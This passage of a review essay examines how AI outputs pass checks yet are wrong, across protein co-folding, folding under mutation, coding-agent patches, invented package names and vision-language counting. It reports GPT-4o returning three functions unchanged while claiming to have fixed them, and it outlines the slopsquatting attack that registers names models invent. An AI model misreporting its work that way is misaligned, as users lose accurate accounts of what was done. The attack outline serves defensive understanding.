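Quality ratings are less informative. Lyo et al. asked four neuroradiologists to compare conventional and Deep Resolve images from 26 patients without knowing which was which. The average scores were slightly above neutral, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds were functionally equivalent. But the neuroradiologists barely agreed with one another, with agreement scores from 0.06 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreement this large makes a real difference hard to detect, so the ratings are poor evidence that there is no difference.

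### Ligands that stay when their binding site is gone

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called *residues*, that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein, and a molecule that binds this way is called a *ligand*. *Co-folding models* such as AlphaFold 3 predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together. Researchers usually score a prediction by its RMSD, a kind of average distance between the predicted and real positions of the ligand's atoms. They count a prediction as correct if the RMSD is below 2 ångströms, about the width of an atom.

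AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands correctly on one common test, compared with 38% for the best earlier deep-learning method. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether this accuracy comes from physics or from patterns in the training data. They altered the residues that hold a ligand in place and checked whether the predicted ligand moved.

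Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. They selected the 11 residues whose side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids, came within 3.5 ångströms of the ATP. They then changed all 11 in three ways:

- *Removal* replaced each residue with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which has almost no side chain to hold the ligand.
- *Packing* replaced each one with phenylalanine, whose bulky, water-repelling ring should fill the pocket.
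- *Inversion* replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity, which should turn attraction into repulsion or block the pocket.

For inversion, they measured the difference between amino acids i and j by the Miyata distance,

d = √[(Δp/σₚ)² + (Δv/σᵥ)²]

where Δp and Δv are the differences in polarity and volume, and σₚ and σᵥ are the standard deviations of those differences. Small alanine became bulky tryptophan, for example, and positively charged lysine became glycine.

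Masters and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay in each version of the pocket.

| Binding site | Simulated probability that ATP is bound | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | ATP in the pocket, in roughly the right position |
| Removal | 42% | ATP still bound in much the same way |
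| Packing | 0% | ATP wholly inside the pocket in two models; moved, but still drawn towards it, in the others |
| Inversion | 0% | ATP still in the original pocket |

The packing and inversion results are the strongest evidence of error. Some of these predictions also had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The removal result is much weaker evidence because the simulations suggest that ATP would often remain. It can still touch the protein's backbone, and nothing blocks its way into the pocket. The simulations are approximations, but where they give an estimate of zero, there is little doubt about the direction of the prediction's error.

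After inversion, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 made a small local adjustment, stacking part of the ATP against a newly introduced tryptophan. This arrangement is favourable in itself, but both models still placed the ATP in a pocket where it should no longer bind.

All four models were trained on CDK2 with ATP, so they might have memorised it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MEK1, another enzyme with an ATP pocket, in a complex with an inhibitor that was in none of the training sets. Three of the four models placed the inhibitor correctly in the original protein and kept it in almost the same position after each of the three changes. RoseTTAFold All-Atom never placed it correctly, even in the original protein. Memorisation of the exact complex can't explain these results, but training on similar pockets still could.

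The researchers then applied the three changes to 285 protein-ligand complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. More than half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had originally placed correctly stayed in the same position after each kind of change. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, it placed 78% of ligands correctly in the original proteins, and between 42% and 52% were still in the original position after the changes. Masters and colleagues did not simulate all 285 complexes, so some of these ligands may have stayed for good physical reasons, especially in the removal test.

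One likely cause is the models' inputs. Before predicting a structure, most co-folding models search databases for related proteins and use an alignment of their sequences as evidence about the shape. Changing 11 residues out of roughly 300 hardly affects the search, so it returns the same relatives, whose pockets are still intact. The evidence from these relatives can then outweigh the evidence from the changed residues.

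### Changing the ligand instead

Masters and colleagues also altered the ligand while keeping the protein unchanged. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase largely through hydrogen bonds. Adding methyl groups to glucose removes these bonds one by one and makes the molecule bulkier. In the simulations, the probability of binding fell from 91% to 81% with one methyl group, 6% with two and zero with three.

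None of the models followed this pattern. Boltz-1 kept the sugar near its original site even when it was fully methylated, while AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved it out gradually. Chai-1 removed it completely after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues treat Chai-1's quick response as the expected one. But their simulation suggests that the sugar should usually stay bound after one methyl group, so a prediction can change in the expected direction and still be wrong.

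In a final test, the researchers replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. The simulations never reproduced the original position. At the highest charge, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved the ligand partly out of the pocket, but the other two models hardly moved it.

### Folds that survive heavy mutation

The same insensitivity affects the shape of whole proteins. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) mutated 200 proteins that had entered the public database after AlphaFold 3's training data ended. Half had a single chain and half had several, and 50 in each half had a recognisable relative in the older data.

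They replaced 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the residues, choosing substitutions that should do the most damage, such as replacing a small water-repelling residue with a large polar one. They favoured positions near the middle of the chain, which are more likely to lie in the protein's core. Selecting buried residues directly gave nearly the same results.

Structures were compared using the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1. Two structures that score at least 0.5 usually have the same overall fold. After 40% of the residues had changed, single-chain proteins kept their original predicted fold on average, as did more than 40% of the multi-chain proteins. Proteins without relatives in the training data behaved much like the others. After 70% of the residues had changed, the predictions no longer kept the original fold.

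Other parts of the prediction were less rigid. By the 20% level, about half of the contacts between chains in multi-chain proteins differed from the model's original prediction. Local packing of atoms also deteriorated faster than the overall fold.

Deleting residues usually harms a real protein more than replacing them. But most single-chain proteins kept their predicted fold after Feldman and colleagues deleted 10% of the residues.

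AlphaFold 3's confidence fell slowly as more residues were replaced. Its average ranking score, which combines several measures of confidence, was 0.73 with 5% of residues replaced and 0.62 with 20% replaced. Users commonly treat scores above 0.6 as high confidence, and the average was still just above that threshold at 20% but not at 40%.

ESMFold predicts structure from one sequence without searching for related proteins, and its predictions changed at much lower mutation levels, with a sharp shift between 20% and 40%. For one protein at the 40% level, AlphaFold 3's prediction had a TM-score of 0.75 against its original, while ESMFold's had 0.29. This fits the explanation that evidence from related proteins masks the mutations. But ESMFold is less accurate on ordinary proteins, and nobody has shown that its altered structures are correct.

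### Whether the altered proteins are a fair test

A biologist could reasonably object that AlphaFold 3 fails on proteins whose structures nobody needs to predict. Evolution would almost never produce a protein with 40% of its residues replaced by the most harmful alternatives, and many such chains would probably not fold at all. AlphaFold 3 was also trained almost entirely on stable proteins.

Feldman and colleagues tried to address this objection by testing 15 natural proteins that experiments have shown to adopt more than one fold. They mutated residues or regions that earlier work had linked to the switch between folds. AlphaFold 3's predictions still changed little. At mutation levels up to 40%, their average TM-score against the original prediction was 0.63, and confidence stayed high.

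This weakens the objection but does not remove it. The proteins were natural and the positions mattered, but the researchers chose the substitutions much as before and did not determine the mutated proteins' actual shapes. They compared each prediction with the model's original prediction, not with the known alternative fold. The experiment shows that AlphaFold 3 is insensitive to substitutions at positions where sensitivity should matter most, but it doesn't show what share of real fold switches the model would miss.

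Protein designers also routinely work with unusual sequences. Some design programs repeatedly adjust a sequence and use AlphaFold's prediction to judge each change. If harmful changes barely alter the prediction, the program has little basis for avoiding them.

### Disordered regions and confidence scores

Earlier versions of AlphaFold showed a protein's disordered regions as long, loose loops, which biologists learned to recognise. AlphaFold 3, which builds structures by diffusion, sometimes gave these regions a compact structure they don't have.

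AlphaFold 3's developers reduced the problem by adding structures predicted by an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data, as they described in the 2024 paper that introduced AlphaFold 3. Disordered regions appeared as extended loops in these structures, and AlphaFold 3 learned to draw them the same way. A disordered region has no single true shape, so the loop does not show one. But a biologist can see that the loop is unusual, whereas a neat false fold would look like an ordinary part of the protein.

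As Rathkopf argued, low confidence scores can flag disordered regions, but the scores are less useful for choosing between predictions for the same protein. AlphaFold users normally generate five candidate structures and keep the one with the highest score. Feldman and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 100 proteins with known structures and no close relatives in the training data. It ranked the most accurate candidate first only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. Choosing the wrong candidate usually made little difference, lowering the TM-score by about 0.01 on average and by 0.17 in the worst case.

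Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3 was more confident when the training data contained a template, meaning a protein of similar shape. For the proteins without close relatives, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.59 for single chains and 0.72 for multi-chain proteins) than with similarity to the best template (0.51 and 0.43). These figures do not support their conclusion that confidence reflects the availability of a template more than the quality of the prediction. Familiar shapes may also be easier to predict, in which case even an ideal confidence score would be higher for them.

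### A test on 557 new complexes

The mutation experiments show how co-folding models respond to unusual inputs, but not how often they fail in ordinary drug research. Kim, Correy and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of that in *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes*. Their laboratory had determined but not published X-ray structures of 557 ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein and a possible drug target, so the models could not have been trained on them.

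AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their real positions. Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1, placed 52% within that distance, and DOCK3.7, a conventional program that uses approximate physics to fit ligands into a fixed protein structure, placed 41%. AlphaFold 3 was about as accurate for ligands unlike any in its training data as for familiar ones, so memorisation of ligands does not explain its accuracy.

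The protein itself was not new to the models, however. Up to 326 of the group's other Mac1 ligands were in public databases before the models' training cutoff, and most of the 557 belonged to four chemical groups. All 557 bind in the same active site. A model that put every molecule there, including those that do not bind, would choose the right pocket for all 557, though it would still have to get the position within the pocket right.

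The models did badly when the protein took an unusual shape. Some ligands cause part of Mac1's backbone to flip, and others cause a loop to move by about 8 ångströms. AlphaFold 3 predicted only 4 of the 19 flips and none of the 20 loop movements. It also predicted 8 flips that had not happened. It often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the pocket's shape wrong. Kim and colleagues accept that the crystals may have helped hold some of the unusual shapes in place. But the pattern resembles the results of the mutation tests, where the ligand's position depended too little on the pocket around it.

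Confidence scores were moderately informative here. AlphaFold 3 scored a correct ligand placement higher than an incorrect one 76% of the time. But all the methods misplaced one flexible ligand, and AlphaFold 3 gave its placement a confidence of 86 out of 100. Part of that ligand resembles a familiar component of ATP, and the models reproduced that part's main contacts, which probably explains the high score.

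Agreement between co-folding models is not strong confirmation either. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 tended to make errors of similar size on the same ligands (correlation 0.72). The correlation was only 0.45 between AlphaFold 3 and DOCK3.7, a physics-based program, so a program of that kind is a more independent check than a second co-folding model.

Kim and colleagues then tested the methods on molecules that included many non-binders. Earlier projects had selected these molecules by docking and tested them in the laboratory against three other proteins. The table shows how often each method gave a true binder a better score than a non-binder, where 50% is chance.

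| Target | Compounds tested | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted binding strength | DOCK3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 506 | 56% | 84% | 79% |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 61% | 68% | 77% |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 46% | about 71% | about 71% |

The comparison favours DOCK3.7 because researchers had chosen the compounds by docking. AlphaFold 3's confidence score is also meant to estimate whether a predicted position is accurate, not whether the molecule binds. For the dopamine receptor, the median score was 65.4 for true binders and 66.2 for non-binders. A chemist who treated a high-confidence position as evidence of binding would have done no better than chance on that target.

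## Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Anyone can run code, so it seems easier to check than a medical scan or a predicted protein. Developers usually check a program with automatic tests, each of which runs part of it on a chosen input and compares the result with the correct one. These tests cover only a small share of the possible inputs, and many different programs can pass them all yet behave very differently on other inputs. Passing the tests is therefore much like fitting the measurements in an inverse problem, where a good fit rules out some solutions but leaves many others.

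### Plausible patches

The distinction between plausible and correct patches, or changes to code, comes from research on *automated program repair*, in which software fixes bugs in other software. Many repair systems generate candidate patches and keep the plausible ones, meaning those that pass the tests. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined patches that three such systems had reported as successes. Most of the patches were not plausible, because they failed some tests, but errors in the testing software had hidden these failures. The overwhelming majority were not correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these errors, in which the program under repair was the interpreter for the PHP language, and the patched interpreter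 helped determine whether its own tests passed.

A short example shows how a patch can be plausible but wrong. Suppose a function should return the median of a list of numbers, and a user reports that it returns 3 for the list [1, 3] instead of 2. A repair tool adds two lines:

```python
def median(values):
    values = sorted(values)
    if len(values) == 2:                      # added
        return (values[0] + values[1]) / 2    # added
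    return values[len(values) // 2]
```

The patch looks reasonable, since the median of two numbers is their average. It passes the new test for [1, 3] and the old tests for [7] and [1, 2, 9]. But for [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The bug affected every list of even length, and the patch fixed only the length the user had reported. A correct patch would average the two middle numbers of any even-length list and would get the same test results.

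*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a similar patch for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With SymPy's automatic evaluation switched off, creating a point gave an error about imaginary coordinates even if the coordinates were real. CodeStory, an AI tool, made the library skip the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but SymPy now accepted points that had imaginary coordinates. The developers had corrected the check instead.

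Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of two older repair systems in which incorrect patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. A language model has an advantage over such systems because it has learned what programmers' fixes usually look like and can try those first, but the same knowledge makes its wrong patches look like ordinary fixes.

### How often passing patches are wrong

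Most of the recent figures come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An AI agent receives an issue's description and a copy of the code, then writes a patch without seeing the tests used to evaluate it.

Wang and colleagues studied 877 passing patches from three tools: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They also had a language model write tests to find inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' fix. These tests exposed differences in 260 patches (29.6%), 215 of which had passed all the existing tests.

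Two good fixes can treat an unspecified case differently, so a difference is not always an error. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. They estimated that 11% of all passing patches were wrong, counting only the definite errors. If every undecided patch were also wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

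*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the benchmark's tests and reran patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents, which used models such as Doubao-Seed-Code, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed the old ones (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

The newest model in these studies is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested in *SWE-Proof*. Its patches passed the tests on 85.0% of the 500 issues, but only 58.2% also passed an audit in which a language model searched for inputs on which the patch and the developers' fix behaved differently. The difference is 26.8 percentage points of all 500 issues, or 31.5% of the 425 patches that passed the tests. *SWE-Proof* mistakenly describes it as 26.8% of the passing patches.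 Because this audit counts any difference from the developers' fix, the 31.5% is comparable to Wang and colleagues' 29.6% rather than their 11%.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written contributions to decide whether they would accept them, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would reject roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their decisions. The rejection rate is not an error rate, because maintainers also rejected contributions for poor code quality. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human developers, could not revise their work after feedback.

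| Source of the passing patches | Further check | Share that failed it |
|---|---|---|
| CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands | All of the project's existing tests | 7.8% |
| CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands | Same behaviour as the developers' fix | 29.6% |
| 30 highest-ranked agents | Strengthened tests | 19.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same behaviour as the developers' fix | 31.5% |
| Agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 | Maintainers' approval | About 50% |

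The checks differ too much for the table to show whether passing patches have become more reliable. Some of the rejected patches may also be correct. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that developers often write tests to check one specific change, and such tests can reject other valid solutions. Before their main experiment, Yu and colleagues found new tests of this kind in 53 of the 500 tasks and revised or removed them.

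Tests that a model writes for itself are even weaker evidence, because the tests and the patch can rest on the same misreading of the issue. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 issues with machine-written tests. Of the patches that passed these tests, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the tool revised its patches in response to the machine-written tests, more patches passed them, but the shares that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% and 35.9%.

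### Two studies of failed repairs

Other studies measure failed repairs of every kind, including those that the tests catch. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Ministral3-14B and Qwen3-Coder-30B one attempt at each of 212 real changes from eight open-source projects written mainly in C. Success rates ranged from 0% to 60% depending on the project. The researchers could run a test suite on between 98 and 143 of each model's attempts, and 72% to 87% of these passed. The success rates and pass rates cover different groups of changes, so the difference between them is not the rate at which wrong patches pass.

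In one case, researchers asked GPT-4o to fix three functions in a library of data structures because a bug in them could crash a program. It returned all three unchanged but confidently stated that the new code fixed the problem. Unchanged code passes every test it passed before, so a test suite can expose this failure only if it includes a test for that bug.

In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 and two other models on 832 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects. Between 21.0% and 55.9% of the patches passed the developers' tests, depending on the model and the task. The researchers inspected 812 repairs and classed 72.7% as hallucinations. Their definition of hallucination also covers patches that fail the tests or do not compile, so this figure is a poor measure of wrong patches that pass.

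Cai and colleagues found that the model had mistaken where the bug came from in 45.9% of the hallucinated repairs and had chosen the wrong kind of repair in another 18.5%. When asked which existing tests exposed each bug, the models named exactly the right ones for only 23.0% to 40.9% of bugs. Correct answers to such questions tended to accompany successful repairs. But some patches passed even though the model had explained the failure incorrectly, so a passing patch is not good evidence that the model has identified the cause.

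### Familiar code in an unusual project

A language model predicts code from what usually follows similar code. This works well for most of a program, because programmers follow conventions. But when a project departs from a convention, the text the model receives may show this only once or not at all, while its training data contained the convention many times. The model may then follow the convention where the project needs something different.

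Yu and colleagues give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue asked for a new way to pass a password to a database program, using a setting that accepts only text. Passwords are nearly always text, but Django also had to handle other types, such as whole numbers, so the developers' fix converted the password to text first. Twenty-five of the agents' patches left out the conversion, and all of them passed because the original tests tried only text passwords.

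A similar mistake is harmless if something catches it at once. Chong and colleagues asked for a function that counts the elements in an object in jansson, a C library for handling data. Jansson stores this number in the field `hashtable.size`. GPT-4o and Ministral3 called a function, `hashtable_size()`, and Qwen3-Coder read a different field, `hashtable.entries`. Both names would look normal in a C library, but neither exists in jansson, so the code did not compile. Django's original tests had no such check that could find the missing conversion.

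Agents also add code that was not requested in the issue. In Wang and colleagues' sample of 77 patches, 21 behaved differently from the developers' fix because they contained something extra, and only 4 because they lacked something. Thirteen of the 21 explicitly handled more situations, for example with additional safety checks. This can make a program more robust, but it can also break behaviour that users rely on.

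Sometimes the familiar code is itself a bug. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven older models, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and CodeLlama, on completing code that is prone to bugs. On average, they produced almost as many buggy completions (149) as correct ones (151), and 44% of the bugs were identical to bugs from the code's history. GPT-4's accuracy was 12% on this code and 30% on ordinary code. The models may have memorised the faulty versions, or they may have been misled by the same convention as the original programmer. The study's figures fit either explanation. Newer models may do better.

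Chong and colleagues concluded that in many cases the models succeeded by reproducing changes from their training data. A good result on a well-known project may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will do on a private one with different conventions.

Ma and colleagues tested how much a model gains from knowing exactly what a project requires. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a *formal specification*, a precise mathematical description of what the new code should do. The share of issues on which its patches passed the tests rose from 85.0% to an average of 95.1%. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, which alone raised the score to 88.2%. When the model had to write its own specification from the issue, its score hardly changed. The most common fault in these specifications was that they covered only part of the required behaviour. For this model, working out what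 the project needed was a larger obstacle than writing the code.

### Invented package names

Programmers routinely install *packages* of ready-made code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, usually with a single command. Language models often suggest packages, and some of the packages they suggest do not exist.

Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models from 2023 and 2024 invented package names, using 576,000 code samples. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they referred to, and open-source models invented 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five newer models the same kinds of question and checked every name against the live registries. Their rates ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented 4.09%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2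 each invented about 4.8%.

The large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least for DeepSeek V3.2, which is open. But the best commercial models have hardly improved, since GPT-4 Turbo had already reached 3.59% in the earlier study. The comparison may make the newer models look better than they are, because the questions were public and could have been in their training data. However, the models answered without looking anything up, and an agent that searches a registry as it works might invent fewer names.

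All five models invented the same 104 package names. Churilov suggests two reasons. First, tutorials and forum posts often call packages by informal names, and developers train their models on much the same public text. Second, models extend naming conventions too far. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 used the real package `@opentelemetry/exporter-metrics-otlp-http` alongside `@opentelemetry/exporter-trace-jaeger`, which has a similar name but does not exist. More than half of the 104 shared names differ from a real package's name by only one character.

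As with the co-folding models, agreement among several language models on the same name is not strong evidence that the name is correct.

### Slopsquatting

An invented name usually causes nothing worse than an error message, because the registry has no such package to install. It becomes dangerous if an attacker registers it first, an attack known as *slopsquatting*:

1. The attacker asks one or more models programming questions and collects the invented names.
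2. The attacker uploads malicious packages under those names.
3. A developer asks a model a similar question, and the model suggests one of the names.
4. The developer installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's computer.

The attacker does not need to contact the developer or break into the model. Anyone with an email address can upload a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Churilov's search, which was large enough for such an attack, cost an estimated $1,160 in model fees. One package registered under a shared name could reach users of all five models. Attackers cannot register every name, because four of the 104 belong to a section of npm that only one organisation can use, and PyPI prohibits certain names.

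Within about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 package names that at least one model had invented, or about 1%. At least one of these packages contained malware. Others may have been harmless, since security researchers sometimes reserve names to protect users.

Churilov had accidentally left the list of shared names public during this period, which made it possible to check whether publication attracts attackers. People registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, which are almost identical rates. But with so few registrations, the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

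The models also suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had already removed.

### Why an existence check is not enough

Checking that a package exists before installing it does not protect against a name that an attacker has registered. The check catches only unregistered names, which would have failed to install anyway.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) ran 300 programming requests through a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.3 70B as a backup. More than a third of the requests were designed to provoke invented names. Their detector flagged 179 package references as suspect, but 90 of these used names that were already on PyPI, so checking only whether the package existed would not have caught them.

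That does not mean half of the suspect packages were traps. The detector relied heavily on whether a package had several maintainers and a link to its source code, and many legitimate packages have neither. The name `pil` also accounts for 36 of the 90 flags, and `import PIL` is correct in a program that uses Pillow, a popular image library.

A Python package can have one name for importing and another for installing. For example, `import cv2` works only after the user has installed `opencv-python`. Someone who sees the import line and tries to install `cv2` will get whatever is registered under that name. Churilov therefore counted a correct import line as an error only if the model had also used the same name in an install command.

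A safer check is to compare the package's name with the exact name given in the project's official documentation, to confirm that it is the package the developer wants. Download pages and package descriptions are weaker evidence, because the person who uploads a package writes its description.

### Invented vulnerability reports

Language models also report security flaws in safe code, as they did in experiments reviewed by Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*. In another experiment, researchers renamed variables without changing what a program did, and the models' verdicts shifted sharply. Functions such as `memcpy`, which copies data in memory, can also lead a model to describe a familiar flaw. The description is plausible because programmers do misuse `memcpy` in ways that create real vulnerabilities, but someone has to trace the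 code to find out whether the flaw is there.

False reports written with AI became a serious burden for curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, which paid rewards for reports of real flaws. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports were low-quality AI output and only about 5% were valid. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried requiring people to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and publicly shaming them. None of this stopped the false reports, and the project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

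This changed quickly. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that poor AI reports have not been a problem since March 2026, although almost every report now involves AI. Ending the rewards removed one motive for false reports, and better models may also have helped. Both changes came at about the same time, so we cannot tell from curl's experience how much each contributed.

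## Text and image descriptions that follow expectation instead of evidence

When a language model reports a familiar flaw in safe code, it gives the usual answer even though the code in its input shows otherwise. Models make the same mistake when they describe a picture, solve a puzzle or diagnose a patient without accounting for an unusual detail that should change the answer. A different error occurs when no pattern predicts the answer, as with a stranger's birthday or the title of an obscure paper. A model can learn what such answers look like without learning the answers themselves, so it may produce a well-formed date or reference that is false.

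### Counting the legs of a four-legged parrot

A *vision-language model* joins a language model to a *vision encoder*, a network that turns an image into numbers, so that it can answer questions about pictures. If it says that an ordinary parrot has two legs, it may have counted them or only recognised a parrot. To tell these apart, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduced 554 pairs of realistic images. One image in each pair showed the usual number of some part, and the other a different number, such as a parrot with four legs or a car with six wheels. The models chose from four numbers, which always included the usual count and the altered one.

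Sixteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered images were clearly not hard to read. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, so one person would probably do slightly worse.

On altered images, 77% of the models' errors were the usual count, whereas errors from poor counting alone would have been spread over all three wrong options. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary images (96.9%) but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right, fewer than the open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%). High accuracy on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that a model is counting.

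Models gave the usual count most often where the expectation was strong or the evidence was easy to miss. They gave it for 73% of altered bugs but only 9% of altered buildings, perhaps because a cottage can easily have one chimney or three. They also gave it for about 65% of images with a part removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with a part added. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, but ordinary counting difficulty could explain part of it, since bugs have many thin legs and accuracy on altered images fell as the true count rose above two.

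Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to weaken the expectation:

- Writing "animal" instead of "parrot" in the question made almost no difference, so the name in the question was not the cause.
- Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 percentage points.
- Warning the models that some images had been altered, and telling them to count only what they saw, also raised it by 4.3 points.
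- Letting four open models reason before answering raised their accuracy by 3.8 points.

The researchers switched off reasoning in the main tests and did not report results with reasoning for GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5, so the study does not show how well these two models count when they reason first.

### Evidence that does not reach the answer

A model could miss an extra leg because its vision encoder doesn't register it, or because the rest of the model doesn't use that information. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, using a small model, LLaVA-OneVision-S. At three stages of processing, they trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones using only the model's internal values. They then compared the results with the model's own answers. As a control, they did the same with pictures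 of four or five rectangles, because rectangles don't usually come in a particular number.

| Source of the answer | Four or five legs | Four or five rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after conversion for the language model | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals, although a probe of its last layer could detect most of the extra legs. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge.

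The rectangles complicate this conclusion. The model was right about them only 65.5% of the time, even though a probe on its last layer made no errors and there was no usual answer to fall back on. Some of the gap for animals must therefore come from a general difficulty in turning internal information into a count. In the animal pictures, an image generator had added the fifth legs to existing images, so the probe could also have learned to recognise signs of editing.

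Two newer studies tried to find where models lose the evidence. Alzahrani and colleagues found that two models gave less attention to the relevant parts of an image when they answered wrongly. *Attention* is the weight that a network gives to each piece of its input. But increasing this attention in 14 open models raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each model, so too little attention is at most a small part of the problem.

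Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, asked models to complete sentences about pictures. In one picture, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. Given a sentence about some women playing a game on the beach, a model may fill in "volleyball", which the words alone suggest. In cases like this, four models usually accepted the correct answer (soccer), but they rejected the wrong one (volleyball) only 16% to 30% of the time.

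Fang and colleagues infer that the models detect the right evidence but fail to rule out the misleading alternative. Their questions make this hard to establish, because the right answer was always "yes" when they tested for the evidence and always "no" when they tested for the alternative. A model that answered "yes" to every question would produce the same pattern. Alzahrani and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because vision-language models tend to answer "yes".

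### Familiar puzzles with the trick removed

The same errors occur without images. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the horse's name. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, which removes the puzzle, since three days after Friday is Monday. The study altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

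The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right, but only 50.7% of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the originals. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick.

A memory test links these errors to familiarity. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models were more likely to solve a riddle they could recite, but less likely to solve its altered version. The altered riddles still ended with questions such as "How is that possible?", which suggest a trick, but people who read the same words usually answered correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped looking for a trick in most of the altered riddles, while every other model still looked for one in more than a third of its answers.

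None of the models reasoned at length before answering, so the experiment may exaggerate the problem for models that do. But reasoning does not fully solve the problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-32B, fell back on familiar solutions when given altered competition problems and altered puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues found that eleven models were nearly perfect on classic logic puzzles but did significantly worse than people once the puzzles were changed.

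### Patients with one finding changed

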